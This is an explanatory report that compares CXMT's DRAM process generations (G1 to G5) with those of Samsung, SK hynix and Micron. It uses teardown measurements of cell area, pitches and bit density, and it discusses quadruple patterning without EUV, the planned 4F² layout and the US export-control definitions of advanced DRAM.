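# How far CXMT's DRAM process trails Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and what that means for Chinese high-bandwidth memory

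## How is a DRAM manufacturing process measured and compared?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the programs and data that a computer or phone is using, and loses them when the power goes off. Three companies dominate the market. In the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix took 37.8% and 28.7% of world DRAM revenue, and the American company Micron took 20.6%, according to TrendForce estimates in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, ranks fourth. It started in Hefei in 2016, and its share of revenue reached 9% in the same quarter, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research data in Chen's *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

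How small a memory cell a company can build is a better guide to its technology than its revenue, which is especially misleading in a shortage. Nanya, a smaller company that sells older kinds of DRAM, raised its revenue by 59.9% in that quarter. Cell size also matters for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory that AI processors need. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies (single chips, before packaging) placed beside the processor, and larger cells mean fewer bits in each die of the same area.

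### The memory cell

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which stores one bit as electrical charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the rest of the circuit or disconnects it. The cells form a grid. *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) explains that a wire called the wordline runs along each row, and raising its voltage switches on every transistor in that row. Each cell then shares its charge with the bitline, a wire that runs along the column to a sense amplifier, a circuit that detects whether the small charge represents a one or a zero.

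The transistors sit in small slanted islands of silicon called active areas. Each island holds two cells, which share a single contact to the bitline (*DRAMScope*, 2024).

DRAM factories process whole wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across, and the cost of each wafer depends mainly on the number of processing steps. Shrinking the cell fits more bits on a wafer, which lowers the cost per bit as long as the extra steps needed for finer patterns do not cancel the saving. Micron says its latest process fits over 30% more bits on a wafer than the previous one.

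### How a teardown works

Most of the public measurements come from TechInsights, a company in Ottawa that buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells its findings. TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* is based on one die taken from a package on a server memory module. (DDR5 is the current standard for memory in PCs and servers; LPDDR is its low-power relative for phones.) The analysts photograph and X-ray the package, remove it, and photograph the bare die, whose markings identify the design.

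Analysts then cut the chip at a shallow angle, called a bevel, to expose successive layers of the cell array in a near-top view. For a typical Micron chip, TechInsights also lists cross-sections along the wordline and the bitline, viewed under a scanning electron microscope, and two or three much thinner slices for a transmission electron microscope, which resolves finer detail. Chemical analysis of the slices identifies the materials. Because the cell pattern repeats, an analyst can measure across many lines and divide to get the average spacing, and published spacings are given to a tenth of a nanometre.

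Examining a die from a shop-bought module does not reveal yield, the share of dies that work, because any die sold this way has already passed its tests. It also does not show how many wafers the factory runs or when production began, except that it was before the purchase. Cost has to be estimated with a model. Yole Group's *LPDDR5(X) Comparison 2024* (2024), for example, adds estimates of wafer and die cost to the physical measurements. The source of any yield figure for CXMT is therefore worth checking. The 90% yield that TrendForce relays for CXMT's DDR5 chips comes from the website Wccftech, which took it from another site, MyDrivers, and not from a laboratory measurement.

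### Three pitches and one letter

In a pattern of parallel lines, the pitch is the width of one line plus one gap, and the half-pitch is half of that. Three pitches describe a DRAM array, those of its wordlines, bitlines and active areas. The cell area is the wordline pitch times the bitline pitch. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) reports a wordline pitch of 32.6 nm and a bitline pitch of 37.6 nm on a 1b-generation Samsung chip. Their product is 1,226 square nanometres, which matches the published cell area of 0.00123 square micrometres (µm²).

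Engineers also express a process as one length, the feature size F. All the large makers use a layout called 6F². According to Chipworks (2011), another teardown laboratory, one of every three spots along a wordline where a transistor would fit stays empty in this layout. If the spots lie 2F apart, three of them take up 6F and hold two cells. Each cell needs its own bitline, so the bitlines stand 3F apart. If the wordlines stood 2F apart, each cell would cover 3F × 2F, or 6F².

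In real chips, the wordlines are further apart than the 2F of an ideal 6F² cell. With F at 12.5 nm, Samsung's 1b chip has a wordline pitch of 2.6F and a cell area of about 7.8F². The term "6F²" therefore describes how the cells are arranged, and multiplying F² by six does not give the true cell area.

F has several definitions. *DRAMScope* uses half the smallest pitch on the chip. Micron says that the name of a DRAM process usually corresponds to the half-pitch of the active area. Chipworks tried several definitions on a Samsung chip from 2011 and got 48 nm (half the wordline or bitline pitch), 39 nm (working back from the cell area), 32 nm (half the active pitch along the wordline) and 30 nm (half the active pitch at right angles to the slanted strips). The analyst called the F² number "all marketing hype" in the discussion under the article.

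TechInsights has been consistent in the figures it assigns to processes, though its wording can mislead. Choe (2017) described Samsung's first chip below 20 nm as made on an 18 nm process because he believed 18 nm was the smallest half-pitch in the active pattern. Later TechInsights figures match a third of the bitline pitch, not half the active pitch it reports.

| Chip | Active pitch, halved | Bitline pitch ÷ 3 | F as published |
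|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 1x | 18.0 nm | 18.0 nm | 18 nm |
| Samsung 1b | 11.8 nm | 12.5 nm | 12.5 nm |
| SK hynix 1b | 11.7 nm | 12.6 nm | 12.6 nm |
| Micron 1b | 12.0 nm | 13.0 nm | 13.1 nm |

The three CXMT generations in Choe's 2025 slides follow the same rule to within 0.2 nm. The discrepancy probably arises because the active areas are slanted strips. On the 2011 Samsung chip, the active pitch was 64 nm along the wordline but 60 nm straight across the strips, a ratio of 0.94. On the 1b chips, the reported active pitch is 0.92 to 0.94 times the pitch along the wordline implied by the bitline pitch. TechInsights now seems to report the active pitch straight across the strips but still derive F along the wordline, where the half-pitch is a third of the bitline pitch. This is an inference from the numbers, since the slides give no formula.

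Comparing one company's active half-pitch with another's F introduces an error of 6 to 8%. This error can be nearly as large as the step between successive generations, which TechInsights put at 8.2% for Samsung's move from 1y to 1z.

### Node names and dates

A process generation is called a node. According to Micron, chipmakers used to name a node after the size of its smallest feature, but below 20 nm memory makers replaced the exact numbers with 1x, 1y and 1z. Having reached the end of the alphabet, Micron switched to Greek letters for the next nodes, 1α, 1β and 1γ, which are generally written 1a, 1b and 1c.

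| Node | In production at the leaders | F as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2016–2017 | 18 nm (Samsung) |
| 1y | by 2019 | about 17 nm (Samsung) |
| 1z | 2019 | 15.7 nm (Samsung), 15.9 nm (Micron) |
| 1a | end of 2020, in volume in 2021 | 14.4 nm (Micron) |
| 1b | late 2022 to 2023 | 12.5 to 13.1 nm (all three) |
| 1c | 2025 | |

These dates are imprecise because they mark different events. The 1z date is the year of a mass-production announcement, reported in Embedded Computing Design's *Micron to Produce 1z Nanometer DRAM Process Node* (2019). The 1a date marks the first shipments, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM*. The earlier 1b date marks samples from Micron, which StatNano (2022) recorded, and the later one marks the start of Samsung's production, which AnandTech (2023) reported half a year later. Any lag calculated from these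 dates is uncertain by some months.

Process names can mislead in other ways too. *Micron Unveils 1α DRAM Process Node* (Hertz, 2021) includes a key that defines 1z as 13 to 11 nm, but no 1z chip in the table is close to that range. "16 nm", the usual label for CXMT's fourth-generation process, is the F that TechInsights calculated, and none of the chip's three half-pitches measures 16 nm. Press reports relayed by TrendForce describe CXMT's process as 17 nm and contrast it with its rivals' "10nm-class" processes, but Micron defines that class as 10 to 19 nm, which includes both.

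### Cell area and bit density

Cell area avoids most of this confusion, but it leaves out the space taken up by sense amplifiers, control logic and input/output circuits. Samsung's 16-gigabit 1b die has about 17.2 billion cells, which cover about 21 of its 36.7 square millimetres, or 57%. Bit density is the chip's capacity divided by its whole area, so it more closely reflects how much saleable memory a wafer yields.

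Bit density also depends on what the chip is for. Micron's 1z process produced 0.234 gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²) in a phone chip that TechInsights measured, 0.241 in the DDR5 chip described in TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*, and 0.247 in an older DDR4 design. Samsung reached 0.299 on a small DDR4 die, also at 1z. The highest of these 1z densities is 28% above the lowest, so a fair comparison uses chips of the same type and capacity.

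Published densities also use inconsistent definitions of a gigabit. Choe's 2025 slides give 446.67 megabits per square millimetre for Samsung's 1b chip, 431.40 for SK hynix's and 435.0 for Micron's. Dividing capacity by die area shows that the Samsung and SK hynix figures use 1,024 megabits to the gigabit, while the Micron figure uses 1,000. With 1,000 for all three, as in the CXMT entries, the densities are 0.436 Gb/mm² for Samsung, 0.421 for SK hynix and 0.435 for Micron. Micron is then almost level with Samsung, and comparing CXMT with the uncorrected Samsung figure would overstate the gap by 2.4%.

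### Printing the lines

To draw these patterns, a machine shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Most DRAM layers use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is far too long to print the finest features unaided. According to Micron, correcting the mask and putting water between the lens and the wafer brings features down to just below 40 nm. Smaller features require multiple patterning, in which the factory prints a sacrificial line, coats both its sides with another material and removes the original, leaving two lines in place of one. Repeating the process gives four lines. Samsung first needed this fourfold version in DRAM at the 1x node, for an active pitch of 36 nm. Each round adds deposition and etching steps, which raise the cost and the risk of misalignment.

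Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nm, can print much finer lines in one exposure than DUV. EUV machines are not sold to China, but their absence may not explain all of CXMT's lag. Samsung made one 1z chip with EUV on a single layer and another without it, and TechInsights found the same cell area in both, 0.00197 µm². Micron did not use EUV until 1c. It made its 1b cell, with an F of 13.1 nm, using only DUV machines, so a DRAM maker limited to DUV can in principle go well below 16 nm.

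## What did teardowns of CXMT's 16 nm-class chip find?

In early 2025, TechInsights reported finding a new generation of CXMT memory in a Gloway DDR5-6000 kit, a pair of 16-gigabyte memory modules for PCs. It was the first chip on the market made with the process CXMT calls G4, according to TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, which put CXMT three years behind Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. SemiWiki reposted a longer text containing the measurements.

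### The G4 die

The kit contains sixteen CXMT dies, each holding 16 gigabits. A die measures 8.19 by 8.18 mm inside its protective seal, or 66.99 mm², which gives a bit density of 0.239 Gb/mm². TechInsights measured an active pitch of 29.8 nm, a wordline pitch of 41.7 nm and a bitline pitch of 47.9 nm. It put the feature size F at 16.0 nm and the cell area at 0.0020 µm².

These figures agree with one another. The wordline pitch times the bitline pitch is 1,997 square nanometres, and a third of the bitline pitch is 15.97 nm. Storing 16 Gb takes about 17.2 billion cells, which cover 34.3 mm², or 51% of the die. The other 32.7 mm² holds the supporting circuitry, spare cells and the extra cells for DDR5's built-in error correction.

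TechInsights matched G4 to the leaders' 1z node, for which it gives an F of 15.8 to 16.2 nm. The cell areas support the match. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Gb D1z LPDDR5 with EUV Lithography Applied* (2021) lists areas of 0.00197 µm² for Samsung's 1z cell and 0.00204 µm² for Micron's, and the area of CXMT's cell is between the two. Samsung's cell at the previous node, 1y, was larger, at 0.00231 µm².

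Other teardowns make it unlikely that the Gloway kit was a one-off. Yole Group's *CXMT G4 DDR5 DRAM*, a cost study of a chip from a Kingbank module, also describes the process as 16 nm and puts the logic circuits around the cells at 55 nm. TechInsights later examined a Powev-branded chip for its *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis*. By January 2026 it also had a phone memory chip, which it analysed in *CXMT CXDB6CCBM-MAA_die G4 16 Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026). That die holds twice as much data as the LPDDR4X die TechInsights had analysed from CXMT's previous process.

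### How CXMT got to G4

Choe sets three CXMT generations side by side in the 2025 slides.

| | G1 | G3 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 8 Gb DDR4 | 8 Gb LPDDR4X | 16 Gb DDR5 |
| Die area | 79.20 mm² | 44.66 mm² | 66.99 mm² |
| Bit density | 0.101 Gb/mm² | 0.179 Gb/mm² | 0.239 Gb/mm² |
| Cell area | 0.0044 µm² | 0.0025 µm² | 0.0020 µm² |
| Active pitch | 45.0 nm | 34.0 nm | 29.8 nm |
| Wordline pitch | 61.0 nm | 46.6 nm | 41.7 nm |
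| Bitline pitch | 72.0 nm | 54.2 nm | 47.9 nm |
| F | 23.8 nm | 18.0 nm | 16.0 nm |
| Leaders' equivalent | 2y | 1x | 1z |

The G1 chip was the first 8 Gb DRAM die from China. TechInsights originally gave it a smaller F of 22 nm, in *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, which placed it between Samsung's 2x and 2y, two 20 nm-class nodes that came before 1x. The cell area is nearly the same in both accounts (0.0045 and 0.0044 µm²), so the definition of F probably changed. Half the active pitch is 22.5 nm, while a third of the bitline pitch is 24.0 nm. Comparing the old 22 nm with G4's 16.0 nm would understate CXMT's progress, because G4's cell takes up less than half the area of G1's.

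The G3 die came from a Tecno Spark 20 phone. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCDM-MA G3 8Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives its area as 44.66 mm² inside the seal and 45.93 mm² for the whole piece of silicon, a difference of almost 3%. The G4 figure of 66.99 mm² also covers only the area inside the seal, so the whole G4 die is slightly larger.

The cell shrank by about 20% from G3 to G4. According to TechInsights, CXMT skipped the 17 nm step that the leaders called 1y, but Li writes in *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* that CXMT moved from 17 nm to 16 nm. The "17 nm" process in such reports is most likely the one that TechInsights measured at 18.0 nm. TechInsights calls the 18 nm process G3, while TechPowerUp calls it G2.

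CXMT changed materials at G4 as well as dimensions. It made the wordlines, which are also the transistors' gates, of tungsten and titanium nitride in G1 and G3, but switched to polysilicon and titanium nitride in G4. Choe lists the same combination for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron's 1b chips, and TechInsights had already found it in Micron's 1z chip. CXMT also added hafnium oxide to the capacitor's insulator. A smaller cell leaves less room for the capacitor, so the insulator has to let it store more charge per unit area to keep the total charge large enough to read.

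### Against the leaders' 1b chips

By the time G4 reached the market, the leaders had moved on to the 1a and 1b nodes. Choe's slides cover one 16 Gb 1b chip from each leader. The table also includes Micron's first DDR5 chip, which was made at 1z. In the table, 16 Gb means 16,000 megabits.

| 16 Gb chip | Die area | Cell area | Cells' share of die | Bit density | Density relative to CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
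| CXMT G4, DDR5 | 66.99 mm² | 0.00200 µm² | 51% | 0.239 Gb/mm² | 1.00 |
| Micron 1z, DDR5 | 66.26 mm² | 0.0020 µm² | 52% | 0.241 Gb/mm² | 1.01 |
| SK hynix 1b, DDR5 | 37.98 mm² | 0.00125 µm² | 57% | 0.421 Gb/mm² | 1.76 |
| Micron 1b, LPDDR5 | 36.78 mm² | 0.00133 µm² | 62% | 0.435 Gb/mm² | 1.82 |
| Samsung 1b, LPDDR5X | 36.68 mm² | 0.00123 µm² | 57% | 0.436 Gb/mm² | 1.83 |

SK hynix's 1b chip is the fairest comparison because it is also DDR5, whereas the Samsung and Micron 1b chips are phone memory. It stores 1.76 times as many bits per square millimetre as CXMT's chip. Ignoring the wafer's edge and the gaps between dies, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 1,860 SK hynix dies or 1,055 CXMT dies.

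The size of the gap depends heavily on the measurement. CXMT's F is 27% larger than SK hynix's, its cell is 59% larger and its die is 76% larger. The gap in cell area is wider than the gap in F mostly because area grows with the square of length, and both companies' cells occupy between 7.8 and 7.9F². The gap in die area is wider still because of the circuitry surrounding the cells.

CXMT's die is 29.0 mm² larger than SK hynix's. The cells account for 12.8 mm² of the difference, or 44%, and everything else for 16.2 mm². This split understates the effect of cell size, because some of the circuitry shrinks with the cells. Sense amplifiers, for example, sit at the ends of the bitlines and have to fit their spacing. If all of CXMT's circuitry shrank in proportion to its cells, matching SK hynix's cell size would reduce the die to 42.1 mm² and close 86% of the gap. Cell size therefore probably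 explains between 44% and 86% of the gap, and SK hynix's leaner circuitry explains the rest.

Circuit design can make a large difference to bit density even when the cell size stays the same. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all had the same cell size at 1z, according to Semiconductor Engineering, yet SK hynix's 16 Gb DDR4 die reached 0.296 Gb/mm² and Micron's reached 0.247. DDR5 needs more circuitry than DDR4, but Micron's 1z DDR5 chip was only about 2% less dense than its DDR4 chip. If CXMT could make its circuits as compact as SK hynix's were at 1z, it could fit roughly a fifth more bits on a wafer without shrinking its cell.

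Cost per bit does not rise in proportion to die area. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit than the leaders' does, which could be well below the 76% difference in area. Two likely reasons are that a 1b wafer needs more processing steps than a G4 wafer and that the leaders do not make all their DDR5 at 1b. Yole Group describes CXMT's manufacturing costs as "competitive", which is compatible with a moderate disadvantage, especially when memory prices are high.

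Yield also affects cost, but the evidence on it is weaker. Wang and colleagues suspect that G4 yields are still below the 85 to 90% they consider normal for a mature 1z process. They infer this partly from CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025, but margins also depend on prices and on how quickly a company depreciates new factories. They expect G4 to account for most of CXMT's DRAM output in 2026, so measurements of G4 remain the best guide to what the company sells this year.

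### How many years behind?

TechInsights measured the three-year gap from 2021, when the leaders began mass-producing 16 Gb DDR5 chips. CXMT started making DDR5 in late 2024, according to Yole Group. Brown (2025) repeated the three-year figure that February in *Chinese memory vendors catching up quickly*, and it is now the usual shorthand for the gap.

CXMT's 16 nm-class die compares well in size with the leaders' first DDR5 dies. It is 1% larger than Micron's (66.26 mm²) and about a tenth smaller than Samsung's (73.58 mm²) and SK hynix's (75.21 mm²).

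Three years understates CXMT's lag in manufacturing technology, because the leaders did not make their first DDR5 chips on their newest process. TechInsights had expected those chips to use 1a, but found 1z in Micron's and 1y in Samsung's and SK hynix's. The 2021 date therefore reflects when the industry adopted DDR5, and by then the leaders had been able to make a cell as small as G4's for some time.

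Micron (2019) announced volume production of 16 Gb DDR4 chips at 1z on 15 August 2019. Samsung (2019) had said in March that its 1z production would begin in the second half of that year. CXMT started in late 2024, a little over five years later. This estimate could be off by some months, but not by enough to reduce the gap to three years.

In early 2025 CXMT was two nodes, 1a and 1b, behind the newest DDR5 chips on sale. The leaders have since added 1c. They took three to four years to get from 1z to 1b, and had been making 1b chips for up to about two years when G4 appeared. The five-year lag is the sum of these two periods. The three to four years is the more useful figure for estimating how long CXMT would need to reach 1b, though using it means assuming that CXMT can work at the leaders' pace without EUV machines.

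Hwang Cheol-seong, a semiconductor professor at Seoul National University, estimated the gap between South Korea and China at two to three years in a newspaper interview that Nenni reposted in *Two Advanced Memory Developments out of China’s Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC)*. That is close to the gap measured by DDR5 but much shorter than the lag at the 1z node, so such an estimate is hard to use without knowing what it measures.

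At the other extreme, Li writes in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, that Samsung and SK hynix introduced 16 nm DRAM in 2016, and calls that node 1y. That date would put CXMT eight years behind, although Li also repeats the three-year figure. The 2016 date is a mistake. Samsung (2016) called the process that entered production that year 1x and described 1y as the next generation, still in development. In its 2019 announcement, Samsung dated the start of 1y production to 16 months earlier, in late 2017. A process with a measured F of 16.0 nm belongs with 1z, which dates from 2019. Samsung's 2016 node is equivalent to CXMT's previous process, G3.

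## How much of the gap did CXMT's 2026 process close?

On 20 September 2026, at the World Manufacturing Convention in Hefei, CXMT announced that its fifth-generation process, G5, had entered mass production. China Daily's *CXMT mass-producing G5 DRAM as new 24Gb chips reach flagship phones* (2026) reports that the first products are two LPDDR5X phone memories built from 24-gigabit dies, and that the company says leading Chinese phone makers already use them in flagship models. CXMT beat a TechInsights forecast, reported by DIGITIMES in early 2025, that G5 would reach only sample production in the second half of 2026.

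### What CXMT announced

The fullest list of figures comes from a company statement reported by Zhang and Tao (2026) in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*. CXMT used quadruple patterning to reach a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in the active areas. The capacitors are 45 times as tall as they are wide (an aspect ratio of 45:1). The extra height makes up for the smaller floor space in each cell.

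G5 also uses high-k metal gates, which replace the usual gate with metal and the insulator beneath it with a material that couples the gate more strongly to the silicon. This lets a smaller transistor switch quickly without leaking much current. DRAM makers use these gates in the circuits around the cells. CXMT says they helped reduce the "core cell array height" to 6,762 nm. That figure probably describes one of the strips of sense amplifiers between blocks of cells, which engineers often call the "core". It cannot be the height of the capacitors, because the cells leave less than 40 nm for each capacitor's width, and a capacitor 45 times as tall as it is wide would be under 1,800 nm tall.

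CXMT says that G5 yields at least 50% more gross dies per wafer than G4. Pan and Baptista (2026) explain in *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* that the comparison uses an 8-gigabit chip as its baseline and counts dies before testing. The new phone chips also hold 50% more data than their predecessors, but multiplying the two gains would overstate the increase in bits per wafer. If G5 fits 50% more bits into the same area, a 24 Gb G5 die is about as large as a 16 Gb G4 die, so a wafer holds about as many of them.

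All these figures come from CXMT. The CXMT chip that TechInsights analysed in January 2026 was still a G4 die. Now that G5 chips are in phones, a laboratory can buy one and measure its die area and its wordline and bitline pitches, which CXMT did not announce. Until a laboratory does this, the cell size has to be estimated.

### From 11.95 nm to a cell size

Half the active pitch fell from 14.9 nm in G4 to 11.95 nm in G5, a 20% shrink. G4 is usually labelled 16.0 nm, but that is its feature size F, a different measure. Comparing 16.0 nm with G5's 11.95 nm would overstate the shrink as 25% and wrongly suggest that G5 fits 79% more cells in the same area.

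Reducing F by the same 20% gives 12.8 nm. If both dimensions of the cell shrink by 20%, its area falls to 64% of G4's, and 1.55 times as many cells fit in the same space.

| | G4, measured | G5, estimated | Leaders' 1b, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active half-pitch | 14.9 nm | 11.95 nm (CXMT's figure) | 11.7 to 12.0 nm |
| F | 16.0 nm | 12.8 nm | 12.5 to 13.1 nm |
| Cell area | 0.0020 µm² | 0.0013 µm² | 0.00123 to 0.00133 µm² |
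| Bit density | 0.239 Gb/mm² | 0.36 Gb/mm² | 0.421 to 0.436 Gb/mm² |

These estimates assume that the wordline and bitline pitches shrank as much as the active pitch. That was nearly true of CXMT's earlier processes, for which the same calculation predicts G3's cell area from G1's to within 1% and G4's from G3's to within 3%.

A larger uncertainty is how CXMT measured the half-pitch. If it measured along the wordline, rather than straight across the slanted active areas as TechInsights appears to do, 11.95 nm would be comparable with G4's 16.0 nm after all, and G5's cell would be about 10% smaller than the smallest 1b cell. The announcement leaves the method unclear, but on the more cautious reading G5 is almost exactly level with 1b, and the 1.55 ratio is close to CXMT's claim of at least 50% more dies.

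The claimed 50% increase in dies per wafer also depends on the circuitry around the cells. Cells cover only about half of G4's DDR5 die, so shrinking them alone would give 22% more dies. To reach 50%, CXMT would also have had to shrink the surrounding circuitry by about 31%. High-k metal gates make that more plausible, but only measuring the die area can confirm it.

G5 fits more dies on each wafer, but CXMT gets more memory to sell only if enough of them work. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production* that CXMT disclosed no yield, cost per usable chip, customer orders or production volume. If 85% of G4 dies worked, for example, G5's yield would have to exceed 57% for a wafer to produce more usable memory than a G4 wafer. It would have to be higher still to lower the cost per bit, because a G5 wafer almost certainly costs more to process.

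### Against the leaders' 1b and 1c

The density estimate in the table applies CXMT's 50% increase to the G4 DDR5 die. SK hynix's 1b DDR5 chip stores about 76% more bits per square millimetre than G4, and on this estimate it would store about 17% more than a G5 equivalent, so G5 would close about two-thirds of the density gap with 1b. A 16 Gb G5 die would measure about 45 mm² against SK hynix's 38 mm². The cells would account for less than 1 mm² of the difference, and the rest would lie outside them.

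Such a chip is not yet on sale. CXMT told investors that its G5 products so far were mainly LPDDR5X and that DDR5 and LPDDR6, the next phone memory standard, would follow, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：基于4F²架构的第六代技术平台DRAM完成工程样片验证* (2026). For now, G5 narrows the gap in phone memory, while the DDR5 that CXMT sells for PCs and servers still comes from older processes.

Luo Xiaodong, a CXMT vice president, said at the launch that the company's process capability was "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes". The estimates support that claim for 1b, but the leaders have been producing the newer 1c since 2025. Micron reports that its version of 1c, called 1γ, fits 30% more bits on a wafer than 1b. Applied to Micron's 1b phone chip, that gain implies a density of about 0.57 Gb/mm², 1.6 times the estimate for G5. When G4 reached the market, Micron's 1b chip was 1.8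 times as dense as G4. CXMT has gained much less ground on the newest process than on 1b because the leaders also advanced. If CXMT were still on G4, the ratio would now be about 2.4.

The gap in years has narrowed more clearly. CXMT began making G4 chips about five years after the leaders started 1z production, and G5 chips roughly three and a half years after the leaders started 1b production. CXMT moved from G4 to G5 in less than two years, while the leaders took three to four years to move from 1z to 1b. The size of this gain depends on the estimate that G5 matches 1b and on what CXMT counts as mass production.

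### The cost of working without EUV

CXMT has reached this point without EUV machines, which SK hynix and Micron use at 1c. The smallest half-pitch that DUV can print is just under 40 nm. One round of the sacrificial-line method halves that to about 20 nm, and a second round halves it again to about 10 nm. An 11.95 nm half-pitch therefore needs two rounds, known as quadruple patterning.

By the same arithmetic, G4's 14.9 nm half-pitch was also too small for a single round, so in G5 CXMT extended a technique it was already using. Another 20% shrink would bring the half-pitch to about 9.6 nm, close to the limit of two rounds.

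In each round, the factory deposits the coating, etches it back and removes the sacrificial lines. That makes at least three steps per round and six in all, not counting cleaning, inspection and the etches that transfer the pattern into the layer below. The coating also wraps around the ends of each line, so the factory has to cut the resulting loops apart. In DRAM it must also cut the long strips into short islands, and these cuts need their own masks and exposures.

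The extra steps can spoil chips in two main ways. First, each printed line becomes four finished lines, so an error in the printed line's width or in the thickness of a coating makes some gaps wider than others. Second, a cut can land in the wrong place. With lines 12 nm wide, a cut that is 3 nm off misses by a quarter of a line's width and may damage the neighbouring cell. Small losses add up over many steps, so if each of 50 extra steps ruined one die in a thousand, the factory would lose about 5% of its dies.

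According to DIGITIMES, TechInsights expected G5 to have low yields because it believed advanced DRAM nodes needed EUV. Micron's DUV-only 1b process weakens that argument, since its F is only slightly larger than G5's estimated F. However, Micron could buy the best etching, deposition and inspection equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, while export controls have restricted CXMT's choice. Pan and Baptista report that CXMT worked with Chinese equipment makers on critical steps of G5. The quality of their tools could affect yield as much as the lack of EUV does.

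CXMT has less to imitate after 1b, because Micron joined Samsung and SK hynix in using EUV at 1c. A Chinese equivalent of 1c would need either a DUV process that none of the three has brought to market or a different way of shrinking the cell.

### The 4F² plan

CXMT is trying the second route. Its sixth-generation process will use a layout called 4F², in which an ideal cell measures 2F by 2F instead of 3F by 2F. At the same feature size, the cell takes up a third less area, so 50% more cells fit in the same space. To fit the transistor into the smaller cell, designers stand it upright. Current runs vertically between the bitline and the capacitor, and the cell needs little more than the area where a wordline and a bitline cross. CXMT calls its version the Vertical Surrounded Gate transistor.

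CXMT published research on 4F² DRAM in 2021, 2023 and 2025, including an 8 Gb research array shown at a chip conference in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5*. On 30 October 2026, CXMT said it had validated prototypes that met their main performance targets on the wafer. It plans to send customers samples of a server memory module by the end of the year, but it has given no yield or date for mass production, according to 권 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*.

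Nam (2026), in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance*, questions how much a new layout can help while CXMT's feature size remains large. The measurements suggest it could help a good deal. Real 6F² cells take up about 7.8F², 30% more than the ideal. If 4F² cells exceeded their ideal by the same proportion, a cell would occupy 0.0013 µm² at G4's 16.0 nm feature size, about the same as a 1b cell, and about 0.0009 µm² at the 12.8 nm estimated for G5. Micron's 1c cell would occupy about 0.0010 µm² if the company's 30% gain at 1c came entirely from a smaller cell. On these assumptions, CXMT could make a smaller cell than Micron's without drawing finer lines than G5's.

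The whole die would shrink less than the cells. If cells cover half the die, making them a third smaller reduces the die's area by a sixth and yields 20% more dies per wafer. A larger gain would also require more compact circuitry around the cells.

Micron doubts that switching to 4F² is worthwhile. DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026) reports that Micron prefers to continue with 6F² and later move to 3D DRAM, which builds cells in several layers on one chip. Its objection concerns the capacitors. Every cell needs one, so fitting 50% more cells into the same area leaves each capacitor a third less floor space. G5's capacitors are already 45 times as tall as they are wide, and making them thinner would mean either storing less charge or raising that ratio further. According to 권, CXMT replies that the comparison should include the layout of the circuits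 that read and write the cells.

Samsung and SK hynix are also developing 4F² DRAM, but with less urgency. In February 2026, Samsung presented a working 16 Gb test chip with a 4F² layout, and Nam reports that industry observers expect production in 2028. SK hynix told investors in October that it would keep developing 4F² while getting as much as possible from 6F², which it considers proven in stability and cost. Both companies can still shrink 6F² cells with EUV, so they have less reason than CXMT to risk adopting a new transistor early. If CXMT reaches the market first, that may be partly because it lacks alternatives.

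### The US definition of advanced DRAM

American export controls also depend on the measurements used to compare DRAM processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, restricts equipment for making "advanced-node" chips. In December 2024, it defined advanced-node DRAM as having a cell area below 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 Gb/mm². The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) describes the cell-area test, and Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives both thresholds.

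G4 fell just outside that definition, with a cell about 5% too large and a density about 17% too low. Cleary Trade Watch reports that BIS then widened the definition to a cell area below 0.0026 µm² or a density above 0.20 Gb/mm². BIS also added a third test, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. These vias connect stacked memory dies vertically, so the test can cover chips made for HBM even if their cells are large.

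| CXMT process | Cell area | Bit density | December 2024 definition | Wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.0044 µm² | 0.101 Gb/mm² | outside | outside |
| G3 | 0.0025 µm² | 0.179 Gb/mm² | outside | inside |
| G4 | 0.0020 µm² | 0.239 Gb/mm² | outside | inside |
| G5 (estimate) | 0.0013 µm² | 0.36 Gb/mm² | inside | inside |

A chip needs to meet only one of the tests, so cell area is enough to put even the G3 chip that TechInsights measured within the wider definition. G5 falls within both definitions by enough that errors in the estimates are unlikely to change that.

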